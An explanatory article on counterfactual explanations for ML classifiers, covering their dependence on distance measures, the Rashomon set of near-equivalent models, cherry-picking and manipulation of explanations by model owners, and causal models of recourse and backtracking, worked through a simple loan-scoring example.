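# How counterfactual explanations depend on causal assumptions and on the choice of model, and what that means for interpretability claims

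## What is a counterfactual explanation, and which models does it depend on?

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a predictive model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank might tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to an offer. The applicant learns something about the decision without having to understand the model's internal workings, which can involve millions of parameters. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions about people, when lawyers were disputing whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a "right to explanation". Its use has since spread, and Gemou, Gamba and colleagues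 (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, describe it as a common way to interpret and audit machine learning systems.

A counterfactual explanation depends on two models. One is the classifier, the trained model that sorts applications into approvals and rejections. Another classifier trained for the same task may have a different decision boundary. The other is a model, often unstated, of how the applicant's features influence each other. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job will probably save more as well, and the advice the applicant gets depends on whether the explainer accounts for that.

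### The nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a conditional statement. The classifier returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values; had those variables taken other values while everything else stayed constant, it would have returned a different score. For almost any decision a great many statements of this form are true. A tenfold increase in income would presumably also have secured the loan. They therefore treat as ideal the counterfactual that alters the input as little as possible, which turns the search for an explanation into an optimisation problem:

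minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's actual input, h is the classifier, and d is a distance between inputs. The solution x′ is the counterfactual input.

For example, an applicant has income 4 and savings 1, in the same unit of money. A scorer f adds the two numbers and approves totals of at least 7. The applicant's total is 5, so f rejects the application. The nearest approved point in straight-line distance is (5, 2), which has one more unit each of income and savings and is √2, or about 1.41, away.

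With two features and a straight boundary anyone can find this point by hand. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues search numerically. They hold the network's weights fixed and look for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the score, y′ is the score they want, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts. They start the search from several random points, because it can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, and they raise λ until the score comes close enough to the target. On the applicant's case, with a target of 7 and squared straight-line distance as d, a λ of 1 gives the point (4.67, 1.67), whose total of 6.33 falls well short. At λ = 10 the total is 6.90, and at λ = 100 it is 6.99. The procedure resembles ordinary training turned around: training adjusts the weights while the data stay put, and this search adjusts one data point while the weights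 stay put.

Even for the same scorer and applicant, the nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the explainer adds up the absolute changes instead of measuring in a straight line. The applicant needs two more units in total, however they are split, so (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3) are equally near. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. If income varies twice as much as savings across applicants, a unit of income counts half as much toward the distance, and the unique answer is (6, 1), where only income changes. If savings vary twice as much as income, the answer is (4, 3), where only savings change.

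The choice of distance also changed the explanations in experiments by Wachter and colleagues. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each to predict law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade-point average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student, recorded as black, had a grade-point average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a below-average predicted grade. Under plain squared distance, the counterfactual student had a grade-point average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. When each feature was rescaled by its standard deviation, the figures were 3.4 and 33.4. With absolute changes and the median-deviation weights, they were 3.3 and 33.5, so the grade-point average was no longer part of the explanation. All three versions also changed the student's race to white. Plain squared distance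 gave another student a grade-point average of −1.6, because grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores and changing them adds little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues offer the median-deviation distance only as a sensible first choice, to refine for each subject and task.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a 2025 paper, points out that practical algorithms do not solve the minimisation in the definition exactly. It separates strong counterfactual explanations, which are true minimisers, from weak ones, which are simply points with a different label. The point (5, 2) is strong, so we know that f rejects every input closer to the applicant than 1.41. A program that returned (6, 3) would have given a correct counterfactual without that guarantee.

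The other concerns what sort of reason a counterfactual gives. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, derive five types from a set of axioms and find that nearly all existing explainers produce just one of them, a change that is sufficient to alter the outcome for this individual. A necessary reason, by contrast, is a part of the input whose replacement with any other values would have altered the outcome. Raising the applicant's savings to 3 is sufficient to reverse the rejection, but having savings of 1 is not a necessary reason for it, since f would also have rejected the applicant with savings of 2.

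### Understanding a decision and advising a person

People who ask for an explanation may want to know why a decision went against them, or what to do about it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a software engineer whose mortgage application a bank turns down. It rephrases her questions as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reports that the literature generally accepts these two purposes, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still organises the field around them. Wachter and colleagues add a third aim, giving people grounds to contest a decision, which depends mainly on understanding it.

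An action that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one is recourse. Finding the best one is a different optimisation from the one above, because the search runs over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(a; x) over the actions a open to this person, subject to h(x after a) ≠ h(x)

"x after a" means the person's whole profile once the action and its side effects have occurred. An explanation or recommended action is valid for a classifier if the classifier then gives the desired decision. Its cost is its distance from the person's present situation, under a stated distance measure.

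The two problems can have quite different solutions. A person can change some features directly, such as a bank balance. A credit score changes only as a consequence of something else, such as paying debts regularly, and a birthplace cannot change at all. The survey by Karimi and colleagues describes a doctoral student from the Middle East who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Similar students from other countries may well have received one, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is a plausible explanation, but it is useless as advice.

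Distance also measures effort poorly. It is usually symmetric, whereas spending 500 dollars is easier than saving them. Raising school grades from the 50th to the 55th percentile is also easier than raising them from the 90th to the 95th, though the distance in percentiles is the same. Karimi and colleagues conclude that technical work alone cannot settle the right measure of either distance or effort. This seems correct, because whether a change is small for a borrower depends partly on the borrower.

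They think anyone who wants to help the person should put recommendations first, and that the nearest profile matters less if it takes more effort to reach. But the vast majority of the more than 50 methods they reviewed in 2020 computed explanations, because, they say, recommendations require additional assumptions. Several of those methods then treated each difference between x and x′ as an action for the person to take.

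### The classifier and its near-equivalents

Both optimisations take the classifier h as given. Pawelczyk and colleagues observe that the usual methods assume h is the best available classifier and will stay in use, a premise that Barocas and colleagues had listed among the hidden assumptions of counterfactual explanation. There is often reason to doubt both parts of it. Developers try different settings, random seeds, subsets of features and fairness constraints. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that each of these routinely yields other models that perform about as well as the one the developer keeps. Such models are near-equivalent, meaning that their overall performance is too close to justify choosing one over another.

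The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001, asking how anyone could tell which of several equally good models is the correct one. He borrowed the name Rashomon effect from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set turns the idea into a definition. For a class of models H and a loss L that measures how badly a model predicts,

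R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

where h* is the model in the class with the lowest loss and ε is a small tolerance. If the best scorer misjudges 20% of applicants and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every scorer in the class that misjudges at most 21%. Hsu and colleagues give a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3% as typical of the tolerances in use.

Membership therefore depends on the chosen class of models, loss and tolerance. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) consider the usual definition too narrow because it fixes the dataset and the class in advance and compares models on loss alone, while developers also choose how to collect data and evaluate models. Their definition puts two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every performance measure that matters for the task. A lender, for example, might use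 accuracy and the rate of bad loans, each with its own threshold.

How much of the Rashomon set researchers can inspect depends on the type of model. For decision trees and generalised linear models, they can now list the set or represent it compactly, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). For neural networks, computing the set exactly is generally intractable, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those whose loss is within ε of the best in the pool. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this collection the empirical Rashomon set. It contains only models that the chosen training procedures reach, so even if they all yield the same explanation, networks trained by another procedure might yield a different one.

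### The causal picture of the features

The classifier determines which profiles get the loan, but an explainer also needs some account of cause and effect among the features to predict which profile a person will have after acting.

The simplest such account is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means the first directly influences the second. For the applicant, the graph might be a single arrow, income → savings. The graph shows the direction of influence but not its size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a graph contains strictly less information than a set of equations.

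A structural causal model supplies the equations. Each feature gets an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. An example for savings is

savings = 0.5 × income + U

where U might reflect rent, family support or thrift. People with the same income can then have different savings, because they differ in U.

An intervention, written do(income = 6), sets a feature to a value from outside. It replaces the normal equation for that feature and leaves all the other equations in force, so features downstream can change too. To work out the result for one individual, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a three-step procedure from the theory of structural causal models. The explainer first infers the person's noise term from the recorded values. The applicant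 has income 4 and savings 1, so U must be −1. The explainer then fixes income at 6 and finally recomputes the rest with the same U, which gives savings of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. The applicant ends up at (6, 2), with a total of 8.

Changing a variable affects only the variables its arrows lead to, so the intervention do(savings = 3) leaves income at 4 and moves the applicant to (4, 3). Intervening differs here from observing. A bank that knew only that someone had savings of 3 would have reason to guess an income above 4, but raising a person's savings does not raise their income.

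Many explainers use no causal model. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect treats the variables as independent, which amounts to a causal graph without arrows. Under that assumption, do(income = 6) moves the applicant to (6, 1), whereas under the savings equation above it moves them to (6, 2). Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that counterfactual explanations can help people check their records for mistakes, and that mistakes in different entries can reasonably be treated as independent. They also doubt that a company could build an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and then convey it to a lay audience.

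The argument from mistakes seems sound for the purpose they describe, since a clerk who types 4 instead of 5 doesn't change anyone's savings. It applies much less well to advice, because a real pay rise has consequences, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate causal model could help a doctor choose a treatment. The survey by Karimi and colleagues makes roughly the same distinction. Explaining a prediction requires only the relation between the classifier's inputs and its output, while recommending an action also requires the causal relations among the inputs.

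An explainer is uncertain about the two models in different ways. A bank can query its classifier as often as it likes, but it may lack a good reason for using that classifier rather than another member of the Rashomon set. The uncertainty about the causal model is more basic, because the true equations are generally unknown and the explainer has to estimate or guess them.

### Kinds of claim

A result such as (5, 2) can support several kinds of claim, and a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone which one is intended.

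- Some claims concern this one classifier: f would have approved an applicant with income 5 and savings 2.
- Others concern any good classifier for the task. Someone might infer that savings matter for credit decisions in general, or that a person at (5, 2) would get the loan whichever accurate scorer the bank had adopted.
- An adviser makes a claim about what the person can do, namely that earning one unit more and saving one unit more will bring approval.
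- Claims about fairness rest on counterfactuals that alter a legally protected attribute. Wachter and colleagues take a counterfactual that changes someone's race, like the law student's, as evidence that the network's treatment of that person depends on race.
- Researchers who study how a neural network works inside make counterfactual claims too. They alter an internal quantity, such as the activity of a group of neurons, in place of an input feature, and infer from the change in output what that part of the network does.

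## What does a counterfactual explanation establish about the model it was computed from?

Suppose the bank considers only the scorer f. The counterfactual (5, 2) then establishes that f rejects an applicant at (4, 1) and approves one at (5, 2). Anyone who can query f can confirm both decisions. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) concludes that a counterfactual explanation cannot be wrong, because its changes alter the decision by definition, though it may be useless to the person who receives it.

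Explainers sometimes fail to deliver even this. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran three popular explainers on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular data sets and checked every returned point against the model. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced a point that passed this check for 92% of the predictions by ensembles of decision trees and 89% of those by small neural networks. DiCE and Growing Spheres did so for at least 98%. These failures matter little because a single query exposes them. But a query is not enough to show that (5, 2) is the nearest approved input, or that the features it changes are the reason for the rejection.

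### Several nearest inputs

If distance is the sum of the changes, (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3) are equally near, so the bank can tell the applicant that their income was too low, that both income and savings were slightly too low, or that their savings were too low. All three statements are true of f, and they conflict only if the applicant takes one of them as the complete explanation.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held, roughly, that "if S were the case, Q would be" is true when Q holds in the closest possible worlds where S does. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers, so that an explanation joins all the equally close inputs that change the output with "or". In their example, a classifier with three yes/no features outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Switching either the second or the third feature changes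 the output, so the full explanation is "the second or the third", and an explainer that returned only one of them would leave out half of it.

On real data the list can be very long. For the tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to enumerate every nearest input, measuring distance by the number of features changed. The search finished within five minutes for 3,327 of the 3,755 predictions. The number of nearest inputs ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19 and a mean of about 118. The lists are long partly because this distance counts a small rise in income and a huge one as equal changes. A finer distance would break most of the ties, but then the choice of distance would determine which explanation is given, as the median-deviation weights did when they singled out (6, 1) or (4, 3).

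A proof that a point is nearest also shows that every change in it is needed. If the applicant could undo one of the changes and still get approval, the result would be a nearer approved input, which is impossible. At (5, 2), putting savings back to 1 gives a total of 6 and a rejection. At (6, 3), which f approves but which is not nearest, putting savings back to 1 still leaves a total of 7, so the change in savings was unnecessary. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a similar loan case, in which an explainer returns an input that differs from the nearest one only in also changing the applicant's gender from female to male. The gender change has no effect on the prediction, but the applicant would naturally take gender for a cause.

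If a feature changes in a nearest counterfactual, that is thus evidence that the model responds to it, but the lack of a change is not evidence that the model ignores it. Savings do not change in (6, 1), yet f gives them exactly the same weight as income.

The new decision can also depend on the features left unchanged. An income of 6 secures approval only while savings stay at 1 or more. Everyday counterfactuals don't state such conditions, but Ignatiev and colleagues compute both the features to change and a set of features that must keep their current values to guarantee the new decision. For the tree ensembles, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven fixed.

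### Disagreement between explainers

Brughmans and colleagues tested how much the choice of explainer matters when the model stays the same. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets, then explained 200 predictions per model with each of 12 methods, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods were counterfactual algorithms. The other two were Anchors, which gives if-then rules, and SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution.

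One of their cases is a 26-year-old widowed woman in local government whom the model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Two others changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to 28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC's counterfactual was a 39-year-old man with a master's degree whose family relationship is "wife". Between them, the ten algorithms changed 13 of the 14 features.

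The study measured how much freedom this gives a provider by calculating the share of features missing from at least one available explanation and the share appearing in at least one. With all ten counterfactual algorithms to choose from, a provider could leave out any one of 99.6% of the features on average. It could include any one of 62% for the random forests and 63% for the networks, though both figures varied between data sets, with the one for networks ranging from about 20% to 100%.

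The 99.6% is high partly because short explanations omit most features anyway. The algorithm with the shortest explanations changed about 15% of the features, so it alone would leave out roughly 85%. The measure also treats each feature separately, so a provider who wants to hide sex, marital status and family relationship together still needs a single explanation that omits all three. But for someone worried about one sensitive feature, the gap between 85% and 99.6% matters most, because it means that a provider can almost always find an explanation without that feature.

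Some of the disagreement reflects different aims. Six of the ten algorithms look for counterfactuals that resemble real data, and the other four look only for ones close to the original input. But algorithms with the same broad aim also disagreed. The four that look for close counterfactuals together changed 36 to 37% of the features, although each one alone changed between 14 and 40%. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals. The type of classifier made almost no difference to the amount of disagreement.

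### Cherry-picking

When several explanations of a decision are true, a lender can choose the one that suits it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this power unchecked, and it has legal consequences where the lender must give applicants its reasons. Choosing the algorithm is only one way to influence an explanation. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, identify six stages at which a provider can do so, including the training data, the model and the explainer's settings.

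*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not rank first among all the explanations that the permitted models and explainers can produce for one person. The ranking uses a stated criterion and a fixed rule for ties. A bank that promises the smallest total change may therefore give the applicant (6, 1), (5, 2) or (4, 3), depending on its rule for ties, but (6, 3) would be cherry-picked.

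The definition constrains a provider only to the extent that the provider commits to a criterion beforehand. In an example from the same paper, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would approve an otherwise identical man who earns €28,000, a change of two features, or a woman of 31 who earns €26,000 in a permanent job, a change of three. If the provider promised the fewest changes, it must disclose the first. Without a prior commitment, it can look at both, pick the second, and then announce that it ranks explanations by straight-line distance on rescaled features. That criterion is also reasonable, and it puts the second explanation closer, at 1.025 versus 1.044.

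What an outsider can detect depends on access, and Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- **The full stated procedure.** The auditor has the code, the model, the random seeds and the ranking criterion, and can rerun everything. In a test on census data, a provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to minimise distance, the rerun exposed it. When it claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases and 8 discrepancies in the first 100.
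- **Part of the procedure.** The auditor may lack the seeds, for example, and can then only compare averages. Hinns and colleagues paired 100 runs that could change any feature with 100 that could not touch the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so by that measure it looked better than the honest one.
- **The explanations alone.** Detection is then practically infeasible. An exception arises if the provider claims to use a simple type of model and the explanations imply a decision boundary too complicated for that type.

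An auditor can prove cherry-picking by producing one better explanation. But even with full access to the model, they cannot rule it out unless they know every run the provider made, including undisclosed ones. The paper therefore recommends fixing seeds, compute budgets and criteria in advance, preferably through standards for each industry.

Detection is probably hardest in the setting these experiments tested. They used one data set and mostly one explainer, a version of DiCE that tries random changes and stops at the first success. If an explainer solved the minimisation exactly, a deliberate choice would be much harder to pass off as chance.

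### Models trained to mislead the search

A model's owner can cherry-pick counterfactuals without changing the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that an owner can also shape the model so that a standard explainer misleads an auditor. Many explainers search step by step from the person's input and can stop at a counterfactual that is only locally the best. With a flexible network, the search from the true input can end at a distant counterfactual, while the search from a slightly shifted input ends at a close one.

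The owner in this scenario wants to favour one group and still pass a fairness audit. Slack and colleagues trained networks to predict violent crime in US communities and credit risk in Germany. When they applied Wachter and colleagues' method to the crime network, the average cost of recourse was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for other communities, which looks fair. After a small shift to the inputs of the other communities, their average cost fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of its earlier value. Across four explainers and both data sets, the shift reduced the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 20, and the manipulated networks lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy.

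The auditor's counterfactuals in this case are valid, since the network does approve them, but they are not the nearest ones. An exact search would have found recourse that required smaller changes to the original inputs. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed input cut the advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, and the network trained against that defence was less accurate than an ordinary one, at 75% compared with 81%. Slack and colleagues tested the attack only on neural networks, and they assumed that the owner knew which explainer the auditor would use.

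### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier labeled a turtle as a rifle. Searching for such inputs closely resembles searching for counterfactuals, since both involve finding a small change that alters the output.

For a linear score the two can coincide exactly. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that, where the score is locally linear and the settings are right, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attacks all take the step

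(m / ‖w‖²) · w

where m is the shortfall in the score and w is the vector of feature weights. The applicant's score falls short by 2 and f has weights (1, 1), so ‖w‖² is 2 and the step is (1, 1). An attacker and an explainer would both arrive at (5, 2).

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They think the difference lies in what the changes mean to people, who understand a change in income but not a change in a few hundred pixel values. Freiesleben replies that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but no adversarial examples.

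Freiesleben's argument separates the two concepts, but it also shows why a counterfactual search cannot distinguish them, since the minimisation does not use the true label. Whether approving (5, 2) is sensible or a mistake depends on whether people with that income and those savings repay their loans, which cannot be determined from f. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. "With two more pets you would have been approved" is then a true and informative explanation of the model, and it also shows applicants how to exploit it.

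Freiesleben expects mistakes to be more common with images than with tabular data that has a few meaningful features. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest input with another label tends to fall outside that part.

### Does it help to show several counterfactuals?

One remedy is to give people more than one explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a diverse range may often be more helpful than the single closest one, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* proposes combining several explainers to get a richer set. This works well for an applicant who wants advice. Someone who sees (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3) together learns that one unit of income can replace one unit of savings in f, and can choose whichever change is easiest.

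It works less well against a provider with something to hide. Predictions have a median of 19 nearest inputs, and sometimes thousands, so someone still has to select the few that people see, and four varied explanations can all leave out sex. In a partial test, Slack and colleagues had DiCE generate four counterfactuals per person and kept the nearest. The manipulated networks still hid recourse that required changes 4.5 times smaller on the crime data and half as large on the credit data. An auditor who studied all four counterfactuals might have noticed more, but the experiment did not examine this.

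Showing every counterfactual would avoid having to choose among them, but Brughmans and colleagues object that this would overwhelm the recipient and might reveal a confidential model to competitors. Methods that merge many counterfactuals into one summary might also disagree with each other.

An auditor needs a different kind of evidence to show that a feature such as sex does not matter. The simplest check is to change only the recorded sex and run the model again. Ignatiev and colleagues go further by computing a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. In their three-feature example, the output is 0 whenever the second and third features are 0, regardless of the first. For the tree ensembles, such a set had a median of eight features and took about 1.5 seconds on average to find. If the set leaves out sex, changing sex makes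 no difference while the features in the set keep their values, but it might if one of them changed. The proof requires the complete model, and the neural networks in these experiments had only 24 hidden neurons.

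## How do causal assumptions change what an explanation advises?

Advice to a loan applicant to find a better-paid job depends on an assumption about how the extra income will affect their savings. The adviser may also need to know whether a feature helps people repay loans or is only correlated with repayment, because a change that wins approval may not make the applicant better able to repay.

### Actions and their side effects

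Methods that turn a counterfactual explanation into a list of actions assume that making the listed changes will produce the counterfactual input, and that a nearer input takes less effort to reach. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* that both assumptions can fail when features influence each other.

In one of their examples, a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 applies for a loan. The classifier adds the salary to five times the balance and approves totals of at least $225,000. If only one feature changes, the person needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this situation save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000. Someone who aimed for $100,000 would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

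Following the advice can also bring no improvement at all. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that wants a better rice harvest and can choose where to put its paddy. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a higher site, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the move may not improve the predicted yield.

Their remedy is to search over interventions and predict the side effects of each one with the three-step procedure for structural causal models. For the applicant at (4, 1), with savings = 0.5 × income + U, it finds the smallest sufficient pay rise as follows:

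1. **Abduction** recovers the applicant's noise term, U = −1.
2. **Action** sets income to 4 + r, where r is the size of the rise, and keeps the savings equation.
3. **Prediction** recomputes savings with the same U. They become 0.5 × (4 + r) − 1 = 1 + 0.5r, so the total is 5 + 1.5r.

The smallest rise in income that brings the total to 7 is r = 4/3. Income goes up to 5.33, which raises savings to 1.67, and f approves. The endpoint (5.33, 1.67) is 1.49 away from the applicant in a straight line, further than the nearest counterfactual (5, 2) at 1.41. But it takes less effort to reach, because the applicant only has to work for the 1.33 units of income.

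Karimi and colleagues prove that the best intervention never requires more effort than an action read off a counterfactual explanation. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the search over interventions includes those actions. They also prove that making just the changes an explanation lists will in general lead to the counterfactual input only if the changed features don't affect other features.

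Karimi and colleagues studied 50 people whom a model rated as bad risks in a German credit data set. Acting on counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the best interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. The best intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which according to the causal equations would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues estimated those equations by linear regression and used them both to choose the actions and to predict the results, so the percentages show how much effort people would save if the equations were right.

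### When the equation is wrong

Let b be the amount by which the applicant's savings rise when their income rises by one unit. The applicant then needs an income rise of 2 / (1 + b), and an adviser who uses the wrong b will recommend the wrong amount.

| True value of b | Rise needed | Total after a rise of 1.33 | Total after a rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.33 | 7.00 |
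| −0.5 | 4.00 | 5.67 | 6.00 |

An adviser who treats the features as independent recommends a rise of 2. If savings respond with b = 0.5, the applicant gets the loan but earns 0.67 more than necessary. An adviser who assumes b = 0.5 recommends 1.33, and if savings don't respond, the applicant reaches only 6.33 and is rejected again. The second mistake seems worse, because the applicant has made most of the effort and still doesn't get the loan. But assuming independence is not a safe default. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and the applicant's savings shrink, b is negative and a rise of 2 fails too, as the higher site did for the rice.

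Even with the right equation, the result depends on what kind of action the person takes. Suppose the applicant earns one unit more and also tries to save one unit more. If this fixes savings at 2, whatever the income, the total is 7. If the extra unit is added to what the equation produces, savings are 0.5 × 5 − 1 + 1 = 2.5 and the total is 7.5. Karimi and colleagues call the second kind of action an additive intervention. Their examples include borrowing from relatives while still saving from one's salary, and giving insulin to a patient whose body still regulates its own. The adviser has to choose between the two kinds before the search begins, based on what the features mean.

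### Changing the background instead of the laws

An intervention overrides one equation in a causal model and leaves the person's background unchanged. Another reading of "what if" can give a different answer from the same model.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), uses a firing squad to show two ways of reasoning about a counterfactual. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose A had not shot. If this were due to an intervention on A, such as a jammed rifle, B would still have shot and the prisoner would still have died. But one might instead reason that, since A always obeys the captain, the captain can't have signalled, so the court can't have ordered the execution, and the prisoner would be alive. This second way of reasoning, called backtracking, keeps all the causal laws and traces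 the difference back to other background conditions.

In a structural causal model, the laws are the equations and the background conditions are the noise terms. Suppose the applicant's savings had been 3. Under an intervention, income stays at 4. Under backtracking, the applicant might have been thriftier, with U = 1 and an income of 4, or had the same habits and an income of 8, or fallen somewhere in between. To choose among these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds given the actual one. This distribution usually favours backgrounds close to the actual one, but different distributions can yield different answers.

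The same idea can explain a rejection by finding the smallest change of background that would have led f to approve. The applicant's background is 4 for income and −1 for savings. By straight-line distance, the nearest background that brings income plus savings to 7 is 4.92 and −0.38, which gives an income of 4.92 and savings of 2.08. There are now three explanations for one scorer and one applicant: the nearest input is (5, 2), the smallest intervention on income gives (5.33, 1.67), and the nearest background gives (4.92, 2.08).

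The readings are mathematically closer than this suggests. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that if the features uniquely determine the noise terms, then for any intervention, some change of background produces the same result. For example, a background of 5.33 and −1 gives (5.33, 1.67). The readings therefore differ mainly in which changes count as small and in how the change is supposed to have come about.

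Fatemi and colleagues also compared explanations for a 24-year-old woman in the German credit data who wanted $4,308 over 48 months.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Cheapest intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Nearest background | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |
| Both distances combined | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |

They prefer their own backtracking method, which combines the distance between inputs with the distance between backgrounds. Its recommendation raises the monthly payment by 25%, while the intervention, which only shortens the repayment period, raises it by 46%. The larger increase is a reasonable objection to shortening the period, but it is weak evidence for backtracking, because Karimi and colleagues had treated the repayment period as something borrowers cannot set directly. Under that restriction, the intervention method would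 have had to recommend something different.

Backtracking also requires deciding which parts of the background may vary. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make this choice explicit and call the parts that may vary the scope. They use an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues in which X influences Y, and both influence Z. The recorded values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and the question is what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3. If only Y's noise term may vary, the answer is X = 1 and Z = 3, as it would be under an intervention. If only X's noise term may vary, the answer is X = 2 and Z = 4. If only Z's noise term may vary, there is no answer, because changing it cannot make Y equal 3.

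Other features can change even when only one feature's noise term is allowed to vary. On census data, de Aguas and Jullum varied only the noise term for education and looked at values that led to a prediction of high income. Working hours also rose with an average probability of 77%, and occupation changed with a probability of 63%, because education influences both in the causal graph they assumed.

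The most serious difficulty is that observational data cannot show which alternative background belongs with which actual one. De Aguas and Jullum considered people who received an unfavourable decision but would have received a favourable one under an alternative background, and asked how often that alternative included at least a bachelor's degree. When they used only the separate distributions of actual and alternative cases, any answer from 0 to 100% was possible in 16 of 18 set-ups. They recommend reporting how the explanation changes under different assumptions about how the cases are paired.

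The appropriate reading depends on the purpose. Von Kügelgen and colleagues favour interventions for recourse, because a person who acts changes one thing and then experiences the effects of that change. They consider backtracking promising for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. They cite psychological experiments in which people backtracked more readily when asked about the causes of an imagined event than about its effects.

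Backtracking also needs less causal knowledge. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models give the same backtracking answers if each background produces the same features in both, even if their arrows point in opposite directions. The applicant therefore can't learn from backtracking answers whether earning more will increase their savings.

### Winning approval without improving

A bank uses f because it expects the people f approves to repay. Repayment belongs in the causal graph too, and a feature can predict repayment without causing it. Suppose savings predict repayment only because thrifty people both save and repay. The applicant could then borrow two units from a brother, deposit them and apply again at (4, 3). f would approve the application, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay, and perhaps less likely, since they would also owe money to the brother.

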